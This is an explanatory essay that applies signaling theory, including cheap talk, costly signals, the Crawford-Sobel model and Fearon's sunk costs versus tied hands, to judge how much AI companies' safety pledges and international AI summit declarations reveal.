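# Cheap talk and costly signals in AI governance commitments

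## What it means for a promise about AI to carry information

Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence have publicly promised to test their systems before release, protect them from theft, and in some cases withhold a system that turns out to be too dangerous. Governments have signed declarations on AI at international summits. A company or government gives up nothing by making most of these promises, and few carry a penalty for breaking them. Signaling theory, a branch of game theory that grew out of work by economists and political scientists in the 1960s and 1970s, addresses when an observer should treat such a promise as evidence of what the promiser will do.

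### A developer, a promise and an observer

Suppose a company that trains large AI models announces that it will not release any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) sets out the standard model for this situation. The company is the sender, and the receiver is whoever draws conclusions from the announcement, here a government deciding whether to regulate. The sender's type is something it knows about itself that the receiver cannot see. Real developers differ in many ways, but two types are enough to show the problem. A careful developer would hold the model back even at some loss to itself, while a careless one would release it if it stood to gain.

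The sender learns its type and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and then acts. A government would probably leave a careful developer alone and regulate a careless one, so both types would like to appear careful, which makes the signal harder to trust.

If the announcement is only a sentence on a website, the careless developer can publish the same sentence. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call messages cheap talk if they are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. They think such messages can still matter, because people respond to them and this affects outcomes. Cheap talk can also convey information when both sides want the same thing. But a developer that wants to escape regulation and a government that wants to regulate careless developers have different goals.

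The alternative to cheap talk is a costly signal, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it doesn't follow through. The term also covers statements and actions that bring such a loss at the outset, whatever happens later.

However, cost alone does not make a signal informative. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see applicants' schooling but not their ability. The employer can learn about ability from schooling only if schooling takes less money or effort for more able applicants. Otherwise, all applicants face the same wages and costs, so they choose the same amount of schooling.

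His arithmetic also applies to the developer. Suppose the government's trust is worth 1 unit to either type of developer, and the government extends it only to developers that go through outside testing of size *y*. The testing costs a careless developer *y*, since it has to build everything from scratch, and a careful developer *y*/2, since it already does much of the work. If the government requires 1.5, the careless developer stays out because the testing would cost it more than the trust is worth. The careful developer pays 0.75 and gains 0.25. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two types. Below 1 both would take part, and above 2 neither would.

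The sorted outcome is called a separating equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because nobody could gain by changing course alone, and it is separating because different types behave differently, so their behavior reveals their type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike and the receiver learns nothing. In mixed cases, some types share a signal and others do not.

Pooling, in which every type of sender sends the same signal, can be hard to break. In one construction that Sobel gives, the receiver assumes that any sender who departs from the common signal is the worst type, so every sender sends it. This mechanism may explain why every large developer has signed a given pledge. Each company signs because refusing would look bad, so an observer learns little from its signature.

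### How far a signature should move an observer

Most real promises only partly separate careful developers from careless ones. How well a promise separates them is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a careful developer is to make the promise than a careless one. By Bayes' rule, the odds an observer should give that a developer is careful after seeing the promise equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

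Say that an observer gives a developer an even chance of being careful. A pledge goes round, and 95% of careful developers sign it, along with 90% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the developer signs, the probability that it is careful becomes

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The signature therefore raises the observer's probability that the developer is careful from 50% to about 51%. A refusal would have lowered it to 33%, because only 5% of careful developers refuse, compared with 10% of careless ones, a ratio of one half. When nearly everyone signs, a refusal is more informative than a signature, although what it indicates depends on who refuses and why.

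If 60% of careful developers take a step and only 10% of careless ones do, careful developers are six times as likely to take it. An observer who was 50% confident that a developer is careful should become about 86% confident after seeing it take that step. A skeptic who started at 10% should reach only 40%, so two people can interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree about the developer.

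Several weak pledges together are still weak evidence. Five signatures with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would raise a 50% prior to about 57% if they were independent. They usually are not, because a company that signs one pledge for the sake of appearances has the same reason to sign the next four.

These percentages are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real ones for AI developers. The employer in Spence's model can learn them by hiring people, seeing how they perform, and revising his beliefs until they match his experience. An observer of AI has only a few large developers to study and few cases in which a promise has been seriously tested, so the likelihood ratio is a matter of judgment. It still seems worth stating, because it replaces a vague argument about sincerity with a narrower one about how likely a careless developer would have been to do the same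 thing.

### Revealing what a developer is like, or changing what pays

The observer ultimately cares about the sender's conduct, and the sender's type is only one guide to it. A promise can reveal what the sender is like, and it can also change what the sender will find worth doing when the time comes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, describe these two effects as conveying information and shaping the choice space. They define a commitment as a pledge to take or refrain from some future action, and consider it credible if others believe that the sender will uphold it.

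Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a message about one's own plans. A message is self-signaling if the sender wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the sender a reason to carry out the plan. A bare promise to withhold a dangerous model has neither property. A careless developer would also want the government to believe it, and the government's belief does not make releasing the model less profitable.

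A contractual penalty can change how a developer behaves without revealing whether it is careful or careless. If a careless developer would earn $200 million by releasing a model but forfeit $300 million under the contract, it will hold the model back, as a careful developer would. If outside pressure, such as a large customer's demand, leads both types to sign, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the observer learns nothing about the developer's type. But the observer can now expect even a careless developer to hold the model back. Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If a breach has only a 50% chance of being detected, the expected loss falls to $150 million and releasing the model becomes profitable again.

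A sender can also give up the choice itself, for instance by giving an outside body a veto over the release. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, says that a sender can make a threat or promise credible by limiting its own freedom of action in this way or by changing its future payoffs.

Evidence about a company's type becomes outdated when the type changes. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models hold type fixed, whereas in practice decision-makers leave, and those who stay can change their aims. A company whose careful chief executive leaves may keep its old promises on its website for years. A penalty changes the company's incentives and still applies after management changes, but it works only while it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise, and that gain can grow.

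Competition is one reason a developer might break its promise. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which the company that finishes first earns the most. If one company spends less on safety to go faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. A developer that meant its promise could find that keeping it costs far more than expected when a competitor is weeks from release.

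A single act can often both provide evidence about a developer's motives and give it a reason to keep its promise. A developer's willingness to accept a penalty for breaking a promise is evidence that it is careful if careless developers would refuse the penalty. A signal about the sender's motives often also puts its reputation at stake, as Patell and Guest note, which gives the sender a new reason to keep its word.

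### From nuclear strategy to AI policy

The incentive side of the theory is older. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which became central to thinking about nuclear deterrence. In a short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled hitting on the main idea in graduate school, that a bargainer who gives up some of his own options can sometimes limit what his opponent is able to do. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and its opponent has to plan accordingly. He saw the same logic in ancient enemies who exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

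Robert Jervis, a political scientist, asked how the other side should read such behavior. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), he separated signals, which a state can send at little cost, from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the state's make-up to fake. Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. Spence borrowed both words from Jervis but defined them differently. His indices are attributes that a person cannot choose to alter, such as age, and his signals are attributes that a person can alter, usually at a cost. A "signal" is therefore cheap in Jervis and typically costly in Spence, and later usage follows Spence.

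People working on AI noticed the problem before they began using the terms "cheap talk" and "costly signals". By 2020, ethics principles were common among technology companies. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that these principles were non-binding and that outsiders often couldn't check whether developers followed them. They argued that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer mainly because of the laws, norms and institutions around airline safety, rather than its publicity campaigns. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could be false and that someone could test against evidence.

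*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) presents a formal model of an AI race in which players can commit to acting safely before they interact. The commitment stands only if all of them agree. Promises in this model get their force from incentives, because a player who commits and then acts unsafely risks a sanction, either from the other player, who loses some speed by imposing it, or from an outside institution. A player who refuses to commit and acts unsafely faces no sanction, and the model classes this behavior as "honest".

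Two 2023 publications explicitly used signaling theory. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argued that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because a signal must reliably accompany the behavior it stands for. One of her tests is "fakeability", or how hard it is to send the signal without the behavior. CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* sorted costly signals into four kinds and applied them to military AI, government policy and the release of language models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments, a warning relevant to every company pledge.

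Good signals about AI remain hard to design. Brundage gives two reasons in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends. And the information that would prove a developer's good conduct may also expose its trade secrets or compromise its security or its users' privacy.

### The main commitments since 2023

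The main public commitments on AI differ considerably in the consequences of breaking them. When the White House announced its second round of company pledges in September 2023, it described them as voluntary and as a bridge to government action, and named no penalty. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to any they find. The European Union and California have since passed laws on some of the same subjects, with penalties for violations.

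| Date | Who promised | To whom | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies | US government | None stated |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability | US government | None stated |
| From September 2023 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, in safety frameworks | The public | None in the frameworks themselves |
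| May 2024 | 16 AI companies, at the Seoul summit | British and South Korean governments | None |
| February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, at the Paris summit | One another | None |
| From July 2025 | Companies that sign the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | Fines under the EU's AI Act for breach of the legal duties behind the code |
| September 2025 (law signed) | Large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework under California's SB 53 | The state and the public | Up to $1 million per violation |

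## When a costless declaration can still inform

Most public commitments on AI are close to cheap talk, which can still be reliable when a lie would hurt the liar. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows her ability. If it is high, the undemanding job would bore her, and if it is low, the demanding job would wear her out. She has no reason to lie, so the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability and the company will learn nothing from the claim.

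A developer talking to a regulator is probably somewhere between these two cases. It wants to seem safer than it is, but only up to a point. If it exaggerates too much, it may get permission to run hospital systems that it can't run safely, and then take the blame for the harm.

### Why an honest message can be vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a costless message can convey when the sender wants to exaggerate by a limited amount. Suppose that the quality of a developer's safeguards is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows θ, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses how much freedom, *a*, to allow the developer. It wants *a* to match θ, so it loses (θ − *a*)². The developer wants *a* to exceed θ by a small bias, *b*, so it loses (θ + *b* − *a*)².

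Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium takes the same form. The sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, derives the boundaries for this example. On hearing a message, the regulator picks the midpoint of the interval. A developer exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or else developers near it would switch. Its preferred outcome, θₙ + *b*, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints, which gives

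θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width *w*, then *N* intervals have a total width of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, a regulator can tell apart at most *N* messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

With *b* = 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three. In words, they might be:

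| Message | Values of θ it covers | Freedom the regulator allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards are at an early stage" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "We have some safeguards" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Our safeguards are strong" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A developer at 0.40 would like the regulator to allow 0.45. If it truthfully sends the middle message, the regulator allows 0.30. It can exaggerate only by sending the top message, and the regulator would then allow 0.73, which is further from 0.45, so the developer does better by telling the truth.

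The most flattering message is also the vaguest, since it covers more than half of all developers. Together, the three messages still cut the regulator's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.016, or by about 81%. At *b* = 0.1 only two distinct messages are possible, divided at 0.3, and at *b* = 0.25 or more the developer can convey nothing. As Wolitzky notes, both sides do better when the messages are more precise, so the developer's temptation to exaggerate leaves it worse off too.

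In this model, vague phrases like "appropriate safeguards", which critics of AI pledges often complain about, don't prove bad faith, because a regulator would rightly discount a more precise claim that was also costless. But the top message is informative only because developers below 0.47 send less flattering ones. When every company at a summit signs the same text, none has sent a lower message, so signing doesn't show which developers are above 0.47.

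Vague words also make small deceptions easier. Rosenstock compares two vendors. Customers will soon stop trusting one who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg, but one who sells by a loose unit such as the bushel can reduce the quantity a little at a time while still using the same word. The amount of testing described as "rigorous" could shrink in the same way.

Some developers may want as much freedom as possible, however good their safeguards are. In that case no costless claim about overall quality can be informative, but a comparison might be. Wolitzky gives an example from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good sells. If the seller says only which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. By the same logic, a developer that admits its defenses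 against cyberattack are weaker than its defenses against bioweapons may be more believable than one that calls both excellent. The result is fragile because the seller is indifferent between the two statements, so even a slight private reason to favor one good could undo it.

Cheap talk can also fail when nobody has a reason to lie. Every cheap-talk model has a "babbling" equilibrium, where the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to choose them with care. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

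### Promises about what the speaker will do

A pledge is usually about future conduct, so the listener also has to consider whether the speaker will want to keep it. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a group hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins. Each hunter privately knows his cost of hunting, and a successful hunt is worthwhile for him if that cost is at most 1. Before the hunt, everyone casts a costless, nonbinding yes or no vote. A hunter whose cost is above 1 gains nothing from a false yes, since he wouldn't hunt anyway and the hunt would fail without him. The hunters therefore vote honestly, and if the vote is a unanimous yes, they all hunt. If signing an AI declaration were like this, the signatures would be informative.

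The prisoner's dilemma is at the other extreme. Farrell and Rabin describe two partners who each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. A partner who slacks while the other works hard gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. Each partner gets more by slacking, whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard gives neither of them a reason to keep it.

The stag hunt is the difficult case. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis would rather keep her word, because she gets 9 instead of 8. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the message is self-committing. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that Artemis would make the same announcement if she planned to hunt rabbits,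 because she gets 8 rather than 7 when Calliope hunts stag. The message isn't self-signaling, so on his view Calliope should ignore it.

Farrell and Rabin agree that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Talk would have to make Calliope very confident in Artemis, because with these payoffs she should hunt stag only if she is more than 87.5% sure that Artemis will.

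Two AI developers that would each delay a dangerous model if the other did are in a stag hunt, and saying "we'll wait if you wait" might lead both to wait. If each would rather release first even while its rival waits, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and the same statement is uninformative. Much of the disagreement about industry pledges seems to be about which of these games the companies are playing, and readers can't determine that from the text of a pledge.

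There is some reason to side with Farrell and Rabin against Aumann. They point out that if one of two rival firms says "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," the offer fails Aumann's test, because each firm wants the other to cut back whatever it plans to do itself. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and they read the experimental evidence as generally supporting the law. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding which of them should enter a market with room for only one. He found that cheap talk helps them coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

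### Speaking to two audiences at once

AI companies make most of their promises in public, where investors, customers, staff and regulators all hear them. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked how a second listener changes what the first can believe. In their model, the sender knows which of two states is true, and each listener chooses between two actions. The sender speaks honestly in public if, in each state, telling the truth leaves the sender at least as well off as lying, after adding up the effects of both listeners' responses.

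Suppose a developer knows whether its unreleased model is powerful or weak, and wants investors to think it is powerful and regulators to think it is weak. The invented figures below show what the developer gains or loses when each audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

| True state | Investors | Regulators | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful model | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Weak model | −1 | +2 | +1 |

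If the developer spoke to each audience privately, it would lie to investors about a weak model and to regulators about a powerful one, so neither could trust it. When it speaks to both publicly, the two temptations offset each other, and it does better by telling the truth whether its model is weak or powerful. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. The result depends on how much each lie is worth. If hiding a powerful model from regulators were worth 4 instead of 2, the developer would lie in public too.

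A second audience can also do harm, which they call subversion. Their example is a summit meeting, where heads of state may have good reasons to be honest with each other. If the public hears every negotiating statement, the incentive to play to it can leave "only vacuous posturing". A bland communiqué is therefore weak evidence about what governments told each other in private. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory test, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed what senders told the first.

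### What happens when people make costless threats

In theory, cheap talk is least likely to work between opponents. Tingley and Walter (2011) tested this in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* with students playing for money. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn. An entrant could challenge or stay out, and the defender could fight a challenge or give way. Entrants knew that one defender in three was "strong" and preferred fighting. If challenged, the others earned 160 by giving way and 70 by fighting, though they might still fight early on to deter later entrants.

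The students first played five repetitions without communication. Then the experimenters let each defender tell the current entrant, through the computer, whether he or she would fight. No later entrant saw the message, so bluffing could not hurt a defender's reputation for honesty. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every entrant should ignore the threat.

Defenders made threats in 91% of cases, yet the threats still deterred entrants in the first two rounds. In the first round, 83% of entrants challenged when there was no communication, compared with 38% after a threat. In the second round, among entrants whose defender nobody had yet challenged, the rate was 100% without communication and 52% after a threat. From the third round on, threats no longer deterred entrants facing a defender who had never backed down. By then, entrants could see how the defender had treated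 earlier challengers, and they seem to have relied on that.

Entrants can't have learned much from the threats about which defenders were strong. If 91% of defenders threaten and a third are strong, a threat can raise the probability of facing a strong one from 33% to about 37% at most. Some of the effect may have come from a change in how defenders behaved. On average, the same defenders were 16% more likely to fight in the first round after a threat than when they couldn't send one, although this difference was only marginally significant. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may have shown that the defender understood the game. They also suggest that some people may dislike lying or want to be consistent.

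This study is small, with 16 entrants in the main comparison. All of them played the version without messages first, and students may not behave like heads of government or chief executives. Still, *Credible Threats* (2025) reports a newer experiment with results in the same direction. Threats changed people's beliefs, made costly punishment more common and deterred others from exploiting the situation.

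Outside the laboratory, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining exchanges, where buyers' and sellers' interests partly overlap, in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*. Sellers who listed an item at a multiple of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A round number costs nothing to type, but it signals eagerness to sell because only an eager seller wants buyers to draw that conclusion.

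Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that a similar mechanism can operate between hostile states. Besides giving in or resisting, a threatened state can respond in other ways, such as mobilizing troops. A government that makes a threat risks provoking such a response, so the threat can be informative even though it is cheap talk. A developer that warns a regulator about its own next model is in a similar position, because the warning makes restrictions more likely. But the same warning may also impress investors, which would bring back the two-audience problem.

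### Are AI declarations empty signals?

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi argues that international declarations on AI have become worse than useless. He compares them to money because each is worth less when governments issue more of them without more enforcement. Informed observers learn that nothing follows from a declaration and stop responding. The general public sees the activity and assumes somebody is in charge, which weakens the pressure for real regulation. He also thinks governments and companies take part because joining requires nothing of them and refusing could hurt their reputations, which amounts to a pooling equilibrium.

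He doesn't reject all non-binding agreements. Some are "iterative", meaning that they lead toward binding law, as decades of non-binding data protection rules did in Europe. Others are "substitutive" and take the place of law. He offers four signs of the first kind:

- a review mechanism or expiry date
- a timetable for a binding successor
- specific duties for identifiable parties
- some monitoring or reporting

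By this test he classes the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits as substitutive.

Others share his impatience. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a commentary calling the 2023 Bletchley Declaration a jumbled collection of platitudes. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported similar criticism of the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, writes of "summit pageantry". But she also thinks that summits can be catalysts and that voluntary commitments matter in the early stages of regulating a technology.

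Floridi's verdict on Seoul seems too harsh. Alongside the ministers' statement, 16 named companies agreed there to publish safety protocols, a specific duty for identifiable parties. Floridi accepts that evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely would refute him. California has since put a similar duty into law with SB 53. This is a state law, not an international agreement, and it's unclear how much the Seoul pledge contributed to it, but it fits the iterative pattern in which binding rules follow declarations.

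Floridi's claim about false reassurance is harder to judge. A receiver who knows that everyone signs won't be misled by a signature, so the harm requires an audience that takes signatures at face value. Floridi argues that the public is such an audience but doesn't measure what it believes. Specialists can make the mistake too. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, the AI safety community came to Paris in 2025 wrongly expecting governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley. The author admits underestimating how fast political priorities were changing.

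The main reply to Floridi is that declarations help parties with shared interests find each other and coordinate. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, warns that consensus agreements at the United Nations risk being reduced to the weak terms that every party will accept, but says they signal a willingness to talk and make further cooperation possible. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on Bletchley, criticizes softened language but still judges the event far better than no summit, noting that China signed.

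This reply is convincing for some of what a declaration contains. A government that doesn't want to discuss AI risks gains little from more meetings about them, so a government that says it wants to talk is fairly believable, much like a yes vote before the group hunt. The same goes for agreeing on common terms or a shared testing method, if each party would rather use whatever the others use. A promise to put safety ahead of winning is less believable, because a government or company that intends to race would also want its rivals to believe it.

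## How a cost can make a promise believable

A promise to put safety ahead of winning would be more believable if it carried a price that only a sincere company would pay.

### A price that only a careful developer will pay

Suppose that being believed is worth $100 million to any developer, and that the government trusts developers that let outside auditors examine their models and safety procedures. An audit costs a careful developer $40 million, mostly in staff time, but it costs a careless one $150 million because that developer also has to delay releases while it fixes the problems auditors find. So only the careful developer lets auditors in, and it comes out $60 million ahead.

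If the careless developer could get through the same audit for $60 million, perhaps by hiring consultants to tidy its records, both types would let the auditors in, and the government would learn nothing about which type it was dealing with.

The audit still costs the careless developer more in this second case, but Spence noted that such a difference is necessary but not sufficient for a signal to work. A stricter audit that doubled both costs, to $80 million for the careful developer and $120 million for the careless one, would deter the careless developer. But if the only stricter audit cost three times as much as the first, the careful developer would have to pay $120 million, and neither developer would take it. Spence gives a similar example in which schooling is available only in amounts of one or three units.

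A government that saw careless developers admitting auditors would probably no longer fully trust any developer that did so. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, that trust is worth $1 million for each percentage point of the government's confidence that a developer is careful, and that developers who refuse auditors get no trust. As in the second case, the audit costs a careful developer $40 million and a careless one $60 million. If every careless developer admitted auditors, the government would be only 50% confident in an audited developer, and its trust would be worth $50 million, less than a careless developer pays for the audit. If no careless developer did, trust would be worth the full $100 million, and any careless developer would gain by admitting auditors. When two-thirds of careless developers admit auditors, the government is 60% confident in an audited developer,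 so its trust is worth exactly what the audit costs a careless developer, and none gains by switching. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the audit is weak evidence that a developer is careful.

Signals can also waste money. With the original audit costs of $40 million and $150 million, a careful developer ends up with $60 million. If 70% of developers were careful and there were no audits, the government would be 70% confident in each developer, and each would get $70 million. In Spence's job market, schooling can likewise leave even the able applicants worse off than if nobody had any. Making a signal more expensive when it already works doesn't improve the sorting. But Spence assumed for simplicity that schooling taught nothing useful, while a real audit may find a dangerous fault.

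### Paying now, later or only for a broken promise

The developer in these examples pays for the audit whatever it does afterwards. A developer can instead face a penalty only if it breaks its promise. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, drew this distinction for states. Leaders sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands by making a threat or commitment in front of a domestic audience that will punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

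Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing signaling, which works through sunk costs, from commitment, which works through tied hands. Earlier writers had often confused the two.

These two kinds of cost differ in when they arise and in whether they depend on later conduct. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that two other combinations are possible, which he named installment costs and reducible costs.

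| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The final price depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost, such as building a test laboratory | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that the developer gets back by keeping its promise |
| Paid later | Installment cost, such as running the laboratory each year | Tied hands, such as a penalty for breaking the promise |

Quek's example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base abroad, which shows that the United States would defend the host country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. He roughly estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at $260 million a year, compared with $384 million in total for building the weapons storage at existing airbases. The weakness of installments is that the sender may stop paying. A developer that pledges to fund a safety team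 for five years can cut the budget in the second year, so the pledge may need a penalty for breaking it.

A reducible cost makes a promise or threat less costly to carry out. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if their bags are already packed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base, which did little to improve his chances in a war but would have reduced American losses in one. Soviet intelligence also picked up an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received this report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. The effect of the hospital order alone is unclear, because he also had reports that American forces were on high alert and that an attack on Cuba was close.

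An AI developer that promises to pause when a model turns out to be dangerous could prepare by negotiating customer contracts that allow for delays and setting aside enough cash to survive one. An observer would then have more reason to expect it to pause.

For AI promises, whether a cost depends on later conduct probably matters more than when it is paid. In a military crisis, a sunk cost that is the same for every state can still show which states care more about a piece of territory, because those states will pay more to keep it. But when developers try to reassure a regulator, a careless developer may gain more from being believed than a careful one, because regulation would restrict it more. Suppose that trust is worth $100 million to a careful developer and $130 million to a careless one. Only careless developers would then pay a flat fee of $110 million.

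A refundable deposit of $140 million avoids this problem. A careful developer gets it back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. A careless developer that planned to break its promise would forfeit more than it would gain from being trusted. It could instead pay the deposit and keep its promise, but the regulator would have little reason to object to that. Deposits and penalties are designed to cost promise-breakers more, and they do as long as somebody notices the breach. Sunk and installment costs have no such design, so they are higher for promise-breakers only if some other factor makes them so.

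Tied hands also have drawbacks. In Fearon's model, they create a greater risk of war than sunk costs do. A developer that ties its hands by committing to a particular safety test may be stuck with that test after researchers find a better one. Brundage acknowledges that a decisive signal of good intentions may require companies or governments to give up more flexibility than they can accept.

### Testing the proposed AI signals

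In a 2023 CSET brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classify licensing and registration rules for algorithms, and large investments in AI testing facilities, as sunk costs. They classify long-running verification and tools that account for the chips in data centers as installment costs, spending on more interpretable models as a reducible cost, and public commitments to test models as tying hands. These categories describe when and on what condition the sender pays, but not whether an insincere sender would pay more.

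Licensing is the weakest example because the government chooses to impose the rules, while companies bear most of the expense. A government that passes a licensing law against its own industry's wishes does lose political support, so the law may reveal something about that government. A company that obtains a compulsory license reveals much less about itself, because it had no choice.

Even a voluntary license might separate companies by wealth rather than by how careful they are. If the fee and paperwork cost $5 million, a large developer would hardly notice and a start-up might be unable to pay, however careful each was. Spence pointed out that the cost of a signal can vary with one ability and not with another, so the same qualification may be informative for some jobs and useless for others. A license would cost careless developers more if the regulator examined their models and refused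 to license the dangerous ones, but observers would then be learning from the examination rather than the fee.

Test facilities have a similar problem. A government that wants reliable military AI needs somewhere to test it, whether it plans to defend or attack. A large test range is therefore good evidence that a government cares about reliability, but poor evidence of its intentions.

Accounting for chips is a better signal of sincerity. The equipment and staff cost about the same for everyone, but a government or company that wanted to hide a large training run would also have to give up the run or risk exposure. Only the insincere face this extra burden. Its size depends on how well the accounting works, and it would be much smaller if the tool missed half the chips.

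Interpretability research studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers. It can help a developer find dangerous behavior, but also fix bugs and sell to customers who want explanations. Spence warned that if a signal is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop being a signal. Suppose a $100 million research program brings in $90 million through better products. Its net cost is $10 million, which a careless developer would pay for trust worth $100 million. An observer who looked only at the budget would overrate the signal.

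This spending also probably isn't reducible in Quek's sense, because his sender recovers the cost by carrying out the threat or promise, whereas a developer collects the $90 million whether or not it keeps its word. The classification fits better if the spending supports a particular promise, such as not releasing a model until the developer's researchers can explain certain kinds of behavior. Earlier work on interpretability would make that promise easier to keep, and a developer that broke it would lose that part of the return. Spending on methods with no obvious commercial use would also be more informative than spending on methods that improve the product.

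In principle, public commitments to test models penalize the insincere, because only a developer that skips the tests can suffer for breaking its word. The size of the penalty matters. Patell and Guest make the same point about states, whose penalty would have to exceed what even an aggressive government stood to gain. CSET's other examples of tied hands include unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies, and a government could disregard many of these with very little penalty.

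A costly action can also reveal little about a government's commitment. CSET notes that when the United States promotes "democratic AI", built around human rights and privacy, it risks falling out with partners that don't share these values and being accused of hypocrisy. A government that had failed to foresee these costs would bear them too, so they are evidence of its commitment only if it knew about them and went ahead anyway.

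### How people respond to costly signals

Even a well-designed signal fails if the receiver misreads it. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran bargaining games online and in a laboratory at MIT. He randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning they would do better by standing firm, and let senders pay to back up a threat. He set the price so that, in theory, only resolved senders would pay and receivers would know the difference. Senders with high resolve did pay more often, but receivers were no more likely to give way to a sender who had paid than to one who hadn't. When the threat was free, 51% of the online receivers and 56% of those at MIT gave way.

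Unlike Quek's receivers, who ignored an informative cost, people sometimes respond to a cost that isn't informative. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people make promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted the promises that took more effort more often, although the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't say they believed those promises more. A company's visible effort on a safety pledge could mislead people in the same way.

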